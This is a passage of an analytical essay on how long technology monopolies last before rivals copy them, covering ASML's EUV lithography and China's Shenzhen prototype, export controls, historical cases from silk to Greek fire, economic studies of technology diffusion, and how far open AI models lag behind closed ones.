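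The light source then delayed EUV. Cymer had planned to have 20-watt sources working at customers' sites by December 2011, with less than a tenth of the power factories eventually got, and missed even that date. ASML's customers openly complained that the source fell far short of what had been promised. But Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to help pay for the research, and ASML bought Cymer the following year. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's programme, had once predicted volume production by 2006, but the first product containing EUV-printed chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years.

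Japan had started the research, but its two makers of lithography machines, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV before it reached the factories. This was not obviously a mistake at the time, because the technology was years late, needed an entire network of new suppliers, and might never be profitable. ASML became the only maker of EUV machines largely because it kept going. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) likewise credits the company's decision to bet on EUV long before it worked.

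Secrecy mattered much less when EUV was new. CSET's *Key Takeaways Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a summary of VerWey's research, argues that early attempts to protect the technology would have been premature and might have slowed its development. Today ASML lets only selected employees see its designs. But even a rival who had read everything published about EUV would still need the mirrors, the suppliers and people who had made such a machine work.

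Japan and the United States have had little reason to challenge ASML since 2019, because their chipmakers can buy its EUV machines. Its monopoly over them is therefore weak evidence of how hard the machines are to copy, and China's attempt is the more relevant test.

### The controls on sales to China

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. American rules blocked the sales in 2019, according to Fortune (2024). ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

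The restrictions later spread to older technology. In 2022 the Biden administration imposed much broader controls on chipmaking equipment, and Dutch controls that took effect in January 2024 cover some of the more advanced DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers still buy many of the less advanced ones. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

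ASML's engineers also help install its machines and regularly maintain them. According to heise, this is a large part of why the controls work, since even a smuggled machine would be of little use without that help.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had secretly built an EUV machine in a laboratory in Shenzhen. The report, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), relies mostly on two anonymous sources who knew the project. China has neither confirmed nor denied the story. heise, which notes that false reports of Chinese breakthroughs are common, called the report the first realistic view of the country's progress in years.

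The sources said the team finished the prototype in early 2025. It produces EUV light, but it had not yet made working chips. An ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The Chinese engineers failed to build one that small, so they made theirs many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor.

Former ASML engineers led the work, and the sources doubted that anyone could have reverse-engineered the machine without them. In 2019 China began offering semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) or more. Recruiters particularly wanted Chinese-born engineers who had just retired from ASML, since they had the knowledge and fewer professional ties. One recruit received an identity card in a false name with his bonus, and in the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names.

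China's recruits also include Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. His team at an institute in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. ASML makes its employees sign confidentiality agreements, but it has had trouble enforcing them abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support.

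The project got parts from the second-hand market. Its engineers salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others made by ASML's suppliers, sometimes through companies that hid the buyer's identity. They also used Nikon and Canon parts that were subject to export restrictions. About a hundred recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera over each desk records their work, and those who succeed get a bonus.

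China is plainly copying ASML's machines, but the sources said its prototype lags behind them mainly because China cannot get mirrors like Zeiss's. An institute in Changchun made the prototype operational by feeding the EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

The Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In April 2025, around the time the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a machine that a factory could use.

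### What China has shown since

Chinese companies have become more willing to show their work in public. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and says 90 per cent of the components are Chinese. It expects to need three to five years to turn the source into a commercial product, according to *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* in Tom's Hardware.

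Langdao claims an output of 15 watts, about a seventeenth of the 250-watt class that ASML's sources reached seven or eight years earlier, in 2018 and 2019. The real gap is probably wider, because the two companies seem to measure power at different points. ASML measures it at the intermediate focus, after the collector has gathered the light. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports Tom's Hardware's view that Langdao seems to have measured it at the plasma. Langdao's other figures fit that view. It lists a 1,000-watt laser and says that a little over 2 per cent of the laser's power becomes EUV light, which gives about 20 watts before losses in the collector.

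Langdao did not switch the source on at the fair, and nobody outside the company has checked its claim that the source can run for more than 100 hours. The source's stated specifications are similar to those of some of the earliest sources that Western and Japanese companies built in the late 2000s and early 2010s, but the comparison is rough because measurement methods differ.

A second startup, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) to develop its own source, according to the Russian news report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (November 2026). Its founder says it has built China's first engineering prototype of a source that makes EUV light by firing a laser at tin, but the claim to be first seems to conflict with Langdao's exhibit. EUVIC uses solid-state lasers instead of ASML's carbon dioxide ones and builds its mirror from many small segments, so its design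 is not a simple copy. The founder says the prototype is already good enough to inspect chips for defects and test light-sensitive chemicals, which are both much less demanding than printing chips in a factory.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts in South Korea, whose chipmakers use ASML's machines, doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-funded projects need to show results. These are good reasons to distrust the announcements, but they apply much less to the Shenzhen machine, which China tried to hide. The experts may also be overestimating how long China will take, as well-informed Americans did with the Soviet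 bomb and the J-20.

China is further along with immersion DUV machines, the generation just before EUV. These put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and a factory can use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai, Aishengna, was reported to have begun producing them. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin) cites plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at about 130 immersion DUV machines a year. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that a handful of machines does not prove that China can build ones accurate, fast and reliable enough for mass production.

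These machines are not entirely Chinese either. Aishengna absorbed teams from firms including Yuliangsheng, which helped develop China's first advanced DUV machine. That machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to a Financial Times investigation recounted in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the investigation is right, China still depends on German optics even for the older technology, which can use lenses rather than the far more demanding mirrors that EUV requires.

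### How long the monopoly has lasted

The length of ASML's monopoly over China depends on what counts as a working machine. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but Hofman writes that ASML only assigned the team that year and that the team reached its goal in 2006. The table gives both dates.

| Milestone | ASML | China | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype, by the date given to Reuters | 2001 | early 2025 | about 24 |
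| First prototype, by the date in ASML's own history | 2006 | early 2025 | about 19 |
| First test chips | 2008 | none reported by December 2026 | at least 18 |
| First commercial chips | 2019 | none reported by December 2026 | at least 7 |

The 24-year figure is a first-success interval only if a machine that makes EUV light counts as a working example. If the machine must also print something, even the first-success interval has not ended.

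The service interval has not ended, so the roughly seven years it had reached by December 2026 is only a minimum. Even if China meets its official target of working chips from a prototype in 2028, that would not be routine production. If the Korean experts are right, the interval will be at least 17 years.

ASML took 13 years to get from its 2006 prototypes to commercial chips, or 18 if its first prototype dates from 2001. At the same pace, China would get there in 2038 or 2043. It could go faster, because it knows the method works and employs people who have already done it. But ASML spent much of that time making the machine fast and reliable. ASML's *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* puts the output of a production machine at 2,500 times that of the first prototype. If a production machine prints 125 wafers an hour, the first prototype would have needed about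 20 hours per wafer.

China was not trying to copy EUV for most of these 24 years. Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort, which would have started in about 2019. ASML took nine years from starting its programme to shipping its first prototypes, and it had to solve many problems for the first time. China had ASML's former engineers and parts from its machines, but took only about three years less.

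### Did the controls delay China or provoke it?

The best evidence that the controls delayed China comes from people in a position to know. Reuters' sources said that the restrictions had for years slowed China's progress towards making its own chips, and had limited production of advanced chips at Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that helps to coordinate the EUV project. Fouquet also said in September 2024 that existing restrictions were slowing Chinese chipmaking (Sterling, 2024). ASML loses sales because of the controls, so it had little reason to exaggerate their effect, although his remark could also support an argument that no further controls were needed.

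The dates fit the view that export controls prompted China to copy EUV. China began its recruitment drive for chip experts in 2019, the year the United States blocked EUV sales and put Huawei on a trade blacklist. This gave Huawei a strong reason to help build machines it might otherwise never have needed. Chinese lithography companies had long lacked a customer willing to risk an unproven domestic machine, and a factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to take that risk.

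But China wanted ASML's secrets before 2019. The lawsuit that ASML won that year must have concerned earlier events, and the Chinese government had already made independence in chips a goal. The controls probably made an existing effort larger and more urgent.

Both views can be right, because the export controls could lengthen the American lead in chips while shortening ASML's monopoly on the machines that print them. The controls almost certainly kept China from using EUV machines, which it could otherwise have bought when Samsung and TSMC did. Their effect on when China can make its own is much less certain, because they gave it a reason to try but denied it complete machines to take apart and daily contact with ASML's engineers.

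In April 2026, American senators proposed going further with the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling immersion DUV machines to China and to stop servicing those at certain Chinese factories. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's own development. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument is stronger for DUV than for EUV, because China already has a DUV substitute in production. A ban would hurt Chinese chipmakers immediately, since Aishengna cannot come close to replacing ASML's output, but it would also give Aishengna customers with no other supplier. The European Union opposed the bill, the Dutch prime minister called it "extremely unwise", and it was still a proposal in early December 2026, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*.

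## The durations compared, and what larger samples show

The table compares the seven cases, of which only China's attempt to copy EUV machines is still unresolved. Some technologies have two rows because parts of them spread at different speeds. Guns, for example, spread faster than gunpowder. High confidence means that both dates are accurate to within a year or two. Low confidence means that a new find or a different definition could move a date by generations.

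| Technology | Leader | Rival | First-success interval in years | Service interval in years | Open? | Confidence in dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silk farming | China | Byzantium | about 3,300–4,150 | unknown | no | low |
| Porcelain | China | Europe | about 1,100 | unknown | no | medium |
| Porcelain | Saxony | Vienna | about 11 | about 9 | no | high |
| Cristallo | Venice | Antwerp | about 100 | unknown | no | medium |
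| Large mirrors | Venice | France | about 165 | unknown | no | medium |
| Gunpowder | China | Europe | about 223–470 | unknown | no | low |
| Guns | China | Europe | about 38–112 | unknown | no | low |
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 4.1 | uncertain | no | high |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 3 | uncertain | no | high |
| Stealth aircraft | United States | China | 33 | 34 | no, if the J-20 counts | high |
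| EUV machines | ASML | China | 19–24 if making EUV light is enough, otherwise at least 18 | at least 7 | yes | medium |

The first-success intervals run from three years to more than three thousand. The mean is about 680 years and the median is 100 if we take one row for each technology (China's porcelain, cristallo, gunpowder and the fission bomb) and use the lower figures for silk and gunpowder and 24 years for EUV.

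Neither the mean nor the median would help anyone forecast the next case. Silk alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the mean. If southern Uzbekistan replaces Byzantium as the rival in that case, the mean falls by about half, even with the other six cases unchanged. The median is the time Venetian glassmaking took to reach Antwerp, which is no reason to expect a new machine to stay secret for a century.

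All seven cases are also famous, which biases the sample towards long monopolies. By contrast, Brow's example of a short-lived advantage is radar, which is not known as a well-kept secret. He writes that the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a practical radar against a barge on the Rhine in 1904, and that both Germany and Britain developed early-warning radar between the world wars.

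### Leakage, entry and adoption

Economists have collected larger samples that don't depend on famous secrets, but they have measured the time to three different events. Leakage is when a rival learns what the leader is doing or how the technology works. Entry is when a competitor starts selling its own version. Adoption is when a country starts using a technology, whoever made it. South Korea, for example, adopted EUV lithography by buying ASML's machines, and ASML kept its monopoly.

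Information about new technology reaches rivals quickly, according to data from 100 American firms that the economist Edwin Mansfield published in 1985. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a product or process within 12 to 18 months. Once it existed, they generally learned in detail how it worked within about a year. These figures are averages, and the real leaks could have been faster, because a firm may never find out that a competitor has its drawings.

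But a rival can know how something works for years before it can make one, as the Soviet Union did with the plutonium bomb.

Even people who are free to read about a discovery take time to build on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to scientific papers to measure how quickly ideas spread through the American economy. It puts the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Secrecy can hardly explain the lag for science, because the papers were published.

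The best-known figures on market entry come from Agarwal and Gort's *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986* (2001). The paper covers 46 major product innovations in the United States and measures the time from a product's commercial introduction until later competitors began to enter the market. That time averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

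Economists usually find such dates by counting the firms that trade directories list under a product. These counts show when other firms began to offer the product, but not how they learned to make it or when they were first able to. The result is closer to a service interval than a first-success interval.

Entering a market is also quite different from breaking a state secret. A patent publishes a method while forbidding others to use it, so a competitor may know everything it needs and still have to wait for the patent to expire. A competitor may also wait because the market is too small for two producers. Competitors that do enter can usually hire experienced staff and buy equipment openly. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and some of it to growing markets.

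Part of the fall could come from how the sample was chosen. The article appeared in January 2001, so it could not have recorded a wait longer than about 15 years for a product introduced in 1986. If the sample left out recent products that still had no competitors, the later average would be too low. This probably explains only a little of the tenfold fall, since the later average of 3.4 years is far below the longest wait the study could have recorded.

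Adoption takes much longer than entry. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covered 15 technologies, from fields such as transport, telecommunications, steel and electricity, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from how each country's use of a technology grew. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, give a simple version of the equation:

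y = a + bt + c ln(t − T − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount in use in year t, T is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag in years, and a, b and c are constants. Because of the last term, use grows very quickly at first and then more slowly, so the bend in the curve shows how recently a country started using the technology.

If a technology was invented in 1900, a country with a lag of 10 years had been using it for 44 years by 1954, and a country with a lag of 50 years had been using it for four. The last term adds c/44 a year to the first country's growth rate and c/4, eleven times as much, to the second's. A country whose use is still growing rapidly therefore probably started late.

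A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn put the average lag in adopting a technology at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. The draft reports precise and plausible lags for two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of technology and country with enough data. Differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 18 per cent.

However, the 45-year average does not measure how long an inventor can expect to keep a monopoly. A country can adopt the telephone by importing telephones, and most of the 166 countries could not compete with the inventor. A leader usually worries about its strongest rival, which will probably be much faster than the average country.

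### Races between superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom looked at strong rivals in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. Chapter 5 lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. He gives a lag of 49 months for the fission bomb and 36 months for the hydrogen bomb. The other four technologies are in the table below. The last column gives the lag measured by a different milestone, using the dates historians usually give.

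| Technology | First state | Next state | Bostrom's lag in months | Lag by another milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | – |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | 10 months for a flight into orbit |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | Soviet Union first by 15 months, for a full-range test |
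| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | about 60 months for first tests |

Bostrom's lags are about right for the milestones he chose, but two of them depend heavily on that choice. Alan Shepard, the first American in space, made a suborbital flight three weeks after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, but no American matched Gagarin's flight until John Glenn reached orbit in February 1962. For missiles, the choice of milestone also affects which country led. Bostrom counts deployed weapons with a range of more than 5,000 km, which puts the United States first, but the Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957, more than a year before an American one flew its full range.

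Some of his other dates need correcting. The table gives 1953 for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but his lag of 36 months runs to the first two-stage test in 1955, as a note explains. He dates China's intercontinental missile to 1971, which seems to be the year of a first test flight, since China did not deploy one until about ten years later. Britain's date, 1968, refers to missiles it bought from the United States rather than made itself. In the accompanying text, he writes that silk farming reached Byzantium in 522, thirty years before the usual date.

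Bostrom concludes that strategically important projects typically have lags of a few months to a few years. That is a fair estimate when two superpowers are both already trying to build the technology, but he chose races, which leaves out technologies that the rival started on late. Stealth aircraft would have added a lag of more than thirty years to his table. He also measures only the gap to the second state. China, the third country to launch a person into space, did so in 2003, 42 years after Gagarin's flight.

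He gives one example of a monopoly that ended although the secret never leaked. By the early 1970s, cryptographers at Britain's signals intelligence agency knew two of the main ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics, who needed no factory or scarce material, found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

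### How far open AI models lag

More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI has compared closed AI models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

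The estimate is based on an index that combines scores from many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind by that comparison.

How far open models lag depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the real lag about eight months. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside companies whose versions perform worse.

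This lag measures more than copying. OpenAI and Google also publish open models, so part of the gap is between what a company sells and what it gives away. Developers of open models may copy closed ones by training on their answers or hiring people from the leading companies, but they also do their own research. All these companies can already make language models, so the four months measure how long one group takes to match another's score, which is much easier than making something only one company can make. The comparison also starts when a closed model comes out, although its developer may already have had it for months.

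### Have monopolies become shorter?

Most of the larger samples suggest that technologies now spread faster. Entry into American markets sped up about tenfold during the twentieth century. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies reached countries sooner throughout the two centuries they studied, so the change began long before computers. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4 per cent a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

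Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy. They found that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The lag probably did fall, but the size of the fall is doubtful, because a technology invented in 2005 hasn't existed long enough for anyone to observe a 50-year lag.

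Stealth and EUV go against this trend. The J-20 first flew 33 years after Have Blue, about as long as competitors took to enter the market for a new American product around 1900. ASML's customers have been printing commercial chips with its EUV machines for at least seven years, and China still has no equivalent machine. That is already twice the 3.4-year average for late twentieth-century products.

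The two findings are compatible because the samples consist mainly of commercial products. Agarwal and Gort attribute faster entry mainly to knowledge and skills now moving more easily between firms. Secrecy laws and export controls are meant to stop that movement, so a guarded weapon need not follow the commercial trend.

The long intervals for the older cases also include centuries when the eventual rival wasn't trying. The decline disappears if we count from when the rival started. Colbert's agents needed about two years to get France a Venetian-style mirror in the 1660s, and du Paquier needed about two to make porcelain in Vienna. The Soviet crash programme took four years to produce an atomic bomb. China took roughly 13 years from starting the J-20 to flying it, and about six to build an EUV prototype that still can't print working chips.

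The durations in those five famous cases end at different stages of copying, so they cannot show that copying has become slower, but they give no sign that it has become faster. Rivals have more clearly become able to hear about a technology and respond sooner. For most of China's monopoly on porcelain, medieval Europeans had little prospect of making it, whereas Stalin gave the bomb the highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima. A rival may still wait, as China did for about twenty years before it began a stealth fighter.

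The ranges below are rough, and several are based on only two or three cases. They are most useful for choosing a comparison that suits the technology and the rival.

| Type of technology and rival | Rough range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, open developers reaching the score of closed ones | 3–8 months | Epoch AI, allowing for weak public tests |
| Commercial products, other American firms | about 1 year to learn the details, 3–4 years for entry to begin | Mansfield; Agarwal and Gort |
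| Weapons and space projects, a superpower already racing | 1 month to 5 years | Bostrom's six races |
| European crafts, a state that can recruit the workers | about 10–165 years | porcelain in Vienna, Venetian glass and mirrors |
| Complex modern machines, a large state that starts late | about 20–35 years, possibly longer | stealth aircraft, EUV |
| Premodern technologies, a distant region | about 40 years to several thousand | guns, gunpowder, porcelain, silk |

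The last three rows include years before the rival started, which the row for superpower races mostly leaves out. For a determined rival that starts at once, the lower ends of the ranges in those three rows, or even shorter times, are therefore better estimates.

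## Why some monopolies lasted longer than others

Much of the difference between long and short monopolies comes from how late rivals started trying to copy the technology. But a late start does not account for why Du Paquier needed about two years to make porcelain in Vienna, while Tschirnhaus needed fourteen in neighbouring Saxony. The other likely causes are how much contact rivals had with the leader, whether they had skilled workers, how scarce the materials were and how complex the technology was.

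Ideally, we would test each cause by comparing two monopolies that differed in that cause and nothing else. Few such pairs exist, and the obvious candidates usually differ in several ways.

| Cause | Cases compared | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's motive and budget | Atomic bomb and stealth, with the Soviet Union as rival | bomb copied in 4 years, stealth never | complexity, secrecy, the Soviet collapse |
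| Contact and distance | Silk farming in Khotan and Byzantium | Khotan about 250–750 years earlier | demand for silkworms |
| Skilled workers | Chinese porcelain in Europe, Saxon porcelain in Vienna | about 1,100 years and about 11 | era, distance, effort |
| Materials | Uranium for the Soviet Union, kaolin for Europe | found in about a year, unrecognised for over a century | era, state of science |
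| Complexity | Immersion DUV and EUV machines, with China as rival | DUV in production, EUV not | age, whether China could buy them |

### Will, contact and skilled workers

The United States led in both the atomic bomb and stealth, but its main rival, the Soviet Union, built the bomb and never flew a stealth aircraft. The difference may reflect time as well as motive. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority and had one in four years. His successors never gave stealth that priority, but they also had only eleven years between the American announcement of stealth in 1980 and the Soviet collapse. China took about 13 years from starting the J-20 to flying it, so even a determined Soviet programme might have run out of time.

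Britain and France are easier to compare, because they were neighbours of similar size that wanted the same weapon. France began its bomb programme about seven years after Britain and tested its first bomb a little over seven years after Britain. The two programmes therefore took about equally long, even though British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. France lagged further behind the United States almost entirely because its government decided later to build a bomb.

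Khotan and Byzantium probably copied the same incomplete method of silk farming, so comparing them helps show the effect of contact. Khotan was much closer to China and had silkworms centuries earlier. Part of that gap must be due to demand, since for a long time the Romans wanted cheaper silk rather than silkworms. Distance in miles also doesn't reliably predict when a place obtained a technology. Southern Uzbekistan is farther from China than Khotan but seems to have had silkworms long before it, and Europeans, farther away than Korea, were writing about gunpowder a century before Korea obtained it.

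Gunpowder is a better test of whether contact mattered, because the distance between China and Europe stayed the same while the amount of travel changed. Gunpowder stayed in East Asia for most of two centuries, then appeared in a European text only about 35 years after the Mongols acquired it.

Comparing Chinese with Saxon porcelain greatly exaggerates the importance of skilled workers. Vienna could hire men from Meissen, but it also had a recent success nearby to imitate and a founder who was trying to make porcelain. Japan is a fairer test because it already had imported porcelain and suitable clay, but began making its own only after capturing Korean potters. The potters brought several skills at once, which is usually why rivals want skilled workers.

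### Materials and complexity

In the cases of the Soviet bomb and Saxon porcelain, not knowing which material to use delayed rivals much longer than the leader's control of a known material did. The uranium and the kaolin came from the same mountains, the Erzgebirge. The United States tried to buy up the world's uranium, but Soviet prospectors knew what they were looking for and found large deposits there within about a year of Stalin's order. Europeans tried to make porcelain for over a century without knowing that they needed kaolin, though nobody was keeping it from them. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet geologists had far better science than Tschirnhaus did when he worked on Saxon porcelain.

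China has been trying to match ASML in both immersion DUV and EUV lithography during the same decade. It has begun producing immersion DUV machines, but its EUV prototype had not yet printed a working chip when Reuters described it in December 2025. This difference fits the idea that complexity protects EUV, though DUV's greater age could also explain it. On the other hand, Chinese factories could buy DUV machines from ASML, so they had less reason to help a Chinese company develop one.

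The Shenzhen prototype is better evidence, because the same team, with the same budget, had more success with some parts of the machine than with others. Former ASML engineers got it to produce EUV light, but they could not supply mirrors like Zeiss's. A long chain of suppliers seems to protect a technology because a rival has to hire or buy from every important supplier. The protection weakens if one supplier sells to the rival when the others won't, as when a Toshiba subsidiary sold milling machines to the Soviet Union.

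### Britain's bans on emigration and exports

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its skilled workers and machines at home. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the laws. The first textile law dates from 1695. An act of 1718, which other historians date to 1719, also covered skilled workers in the metal trades. Parliament passed further textile laws in 1749, 1774, 1781 and 1782. In 1785 and 1786 it extended the bans to metalworking tools and to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. From 1799 the law treated persuading a coal miner to emigrate the same as recruiting a manufacturing worker. Parliament ended the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting textile machinery in 1843.

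France recruited British workers throughout this period. *On Early Technology Transfer*, published by ERIH, a European network of industrial museums, describes how John Holker, a supporter of the exiled Stuart kings born near Manchester in 1719, spent several decades collecting tools, samples and technical details for the French government. He also persuaded experienced English workmen to move to France. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry, likewise finds that the French kept obtaining British workers and machinery even though the law forbade it.

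By the 1780s, Britain's most valuable secret was how to spin cotton by water power. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), a study of how countries acquire industries, calls the technology "fiendishly difficult" to master. Inventors had patented spinning machines decades before anyone ran a successful mill. Americans who tried to build mills from hearsay failed.

Richard Arkwright had made water-powered spinning a success in England. According to the New England Historical Society, the Rhode Island industrialist Moses Brown and his partners had machinery based on Arkwright's design but could not get it to work.

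Samuel Slater carried the design of Arkwright's cotton-spinning machine from England to the United States in his memory. He had started in an English cotton mill at the age of ten and risen from apprentice to overseer. According to the National Park Service, American bounties for textile technology attracted him, and he memorised the machine's details. He left home on 1 September 1789, telling his mother only that he was going to London, and posed as a farmer on the journey. He took only one document, the record of his apprenticeship, which he hid, according to the history magazine American Heritage. In December 1790 he started the first permanent American cotton-spinning mill, in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, with nine children as its workers.

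Brown's failure and Slater's success are probably the clearest evidence in this history of how much one skilled worker can add. Both attempts had the same location and backers, and the backers already had machinery when Slater arrived. Slater had the mill running within sixteen months of leaving home.

Arkwright's first water-powered mill, at Cromford in Derbyshire, is usually dated to 1771, about 19 years before the first one in the United States. Continental Europe took about 13 years. The German merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann is usually credited with opening its first such mill, near Düsseldorf, in about 1784. The American interval includes the War of Independence, so Britain's laws can't account for all of it. American cotton milling then grew quickly from a tiny base. Atlas Obscura reports that the country processed more than forty times as much cotton in 1835 as in 1790.

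Jeremy, working from Board of Trade records, found that Britain's export controls became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about his research, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. American Heritage disagrees, claiming that British officials intercepted almost all shipments of machinery and caught the workers who tried to leave with drawings.

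Britain found it even harder to stop people from leaving. When Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his cutlery tools, customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get out of England. He answered with a line from a satirical poem, in effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it, and they laughed and wrote it down. British officials abroad could rarely identify offenders. An unusually active consul in Philadelphia once had to carry his reports to a British ship himself to keep American merchants from intercepting them.

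The technology also changed while the bans were in force. At first most of the skill belonged to individual craftsmen, then to small teams of specialists, and later much of it was built into machine tools. After 1824 British engineers could legally go abroad and build machines that they could not legally export. Many manufacturers also opposed the policy. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that the bans limited their market and encouraged other countries to develop their own machines.

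The laws probably delayed copying by a few years at most, though this is a guess. Slater's case suggests that a ban on drawings hardly hindered a well-trained emigrant. The threat of punishment must have discouraged some workers from leaving, but those who stayed left few records, so it is hard to know how many there were. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* attributes the timing of the technology's arrival in the Philadelphia region to markets and technical limits as well as to the laws.

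Britain's export bans and those on EUV differ in both the complexity of the machines and the strength of enforcement, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. A spinning jenny had few parts, while chip equipment has thousands, many of them made in third countries. Modern governments are also far better at enforcing export controls, and companies fear the penalties.

### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine sailors pumped at enemy ships. The empire seems to have kept it secret until nobody could make it any more. According to World History Encyclopedia, the weapon is credited to Kallinikos, who came from Syria in about 668, and only a few people knew the recipe. Light petroleum, probably from around the Crimea, was an essential ingredient. The encyclopedia also lists saltpetre, but this is doubtful because the earliest Arabic instructions for purifying it date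 from about six centuries later.

Rivals of the Byzantines had their own petroleum weapons, but apparently none reproduced Greek fire exactly. *Secrecy, technology, and war* (2017), by the historian Alex Roland, covers the years from 678 to 1204. If the Byzantines kept the weapon throughout that period, their monopoly lasted more than five hundred years. That length may overstate how well secrecy worked, because an enemy that could already set ships alight with ordinary petroleum had less reason to copy the exact recipe.

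Secrecy may also have protected emperors from their own subjects. According to Medievalware, the imperial navy used Greek fire against the fleets of rebellious provinces in 727 and against another revolt in 821. An emperor who expected such revolts had good reason not to teach provincial commanders the recipe.

A secret held by a few people is also easy to lose. Medievalware finds no recorded use of Greek fire by the emperors who ruled from 1185 to 1204, despite their many internal enemies, or in the defence of Constantinople against the Fourth Crusade. World History Encyclopedia does mention fire ships in the siege of 1204, but they could have carried any fuel. A coup or a few deaths could have left no one who knew the method. The empire might equally have lost its supply of petroleum, which would have made the recipe useless.

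Venice had the opposite problem with cristallo, which too many people could make for the craft to die out or stay secret.

### What East Germany gained by spying

Stories about stolen secrets usually leave out the thefts that achieved nothing. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) avoids this problem by using a database of scientific and technical intelligence kept by the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck.

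In a detailed draft, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe a database of 189,725 reports from 2,968 informants in the West. Each report had keywords indicating its subject. Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to assign 151,627 reports to 16 industrial sectors. They then compared the flow of reports with total factor productivity (TFP), the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

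In simplified form, their equation is:

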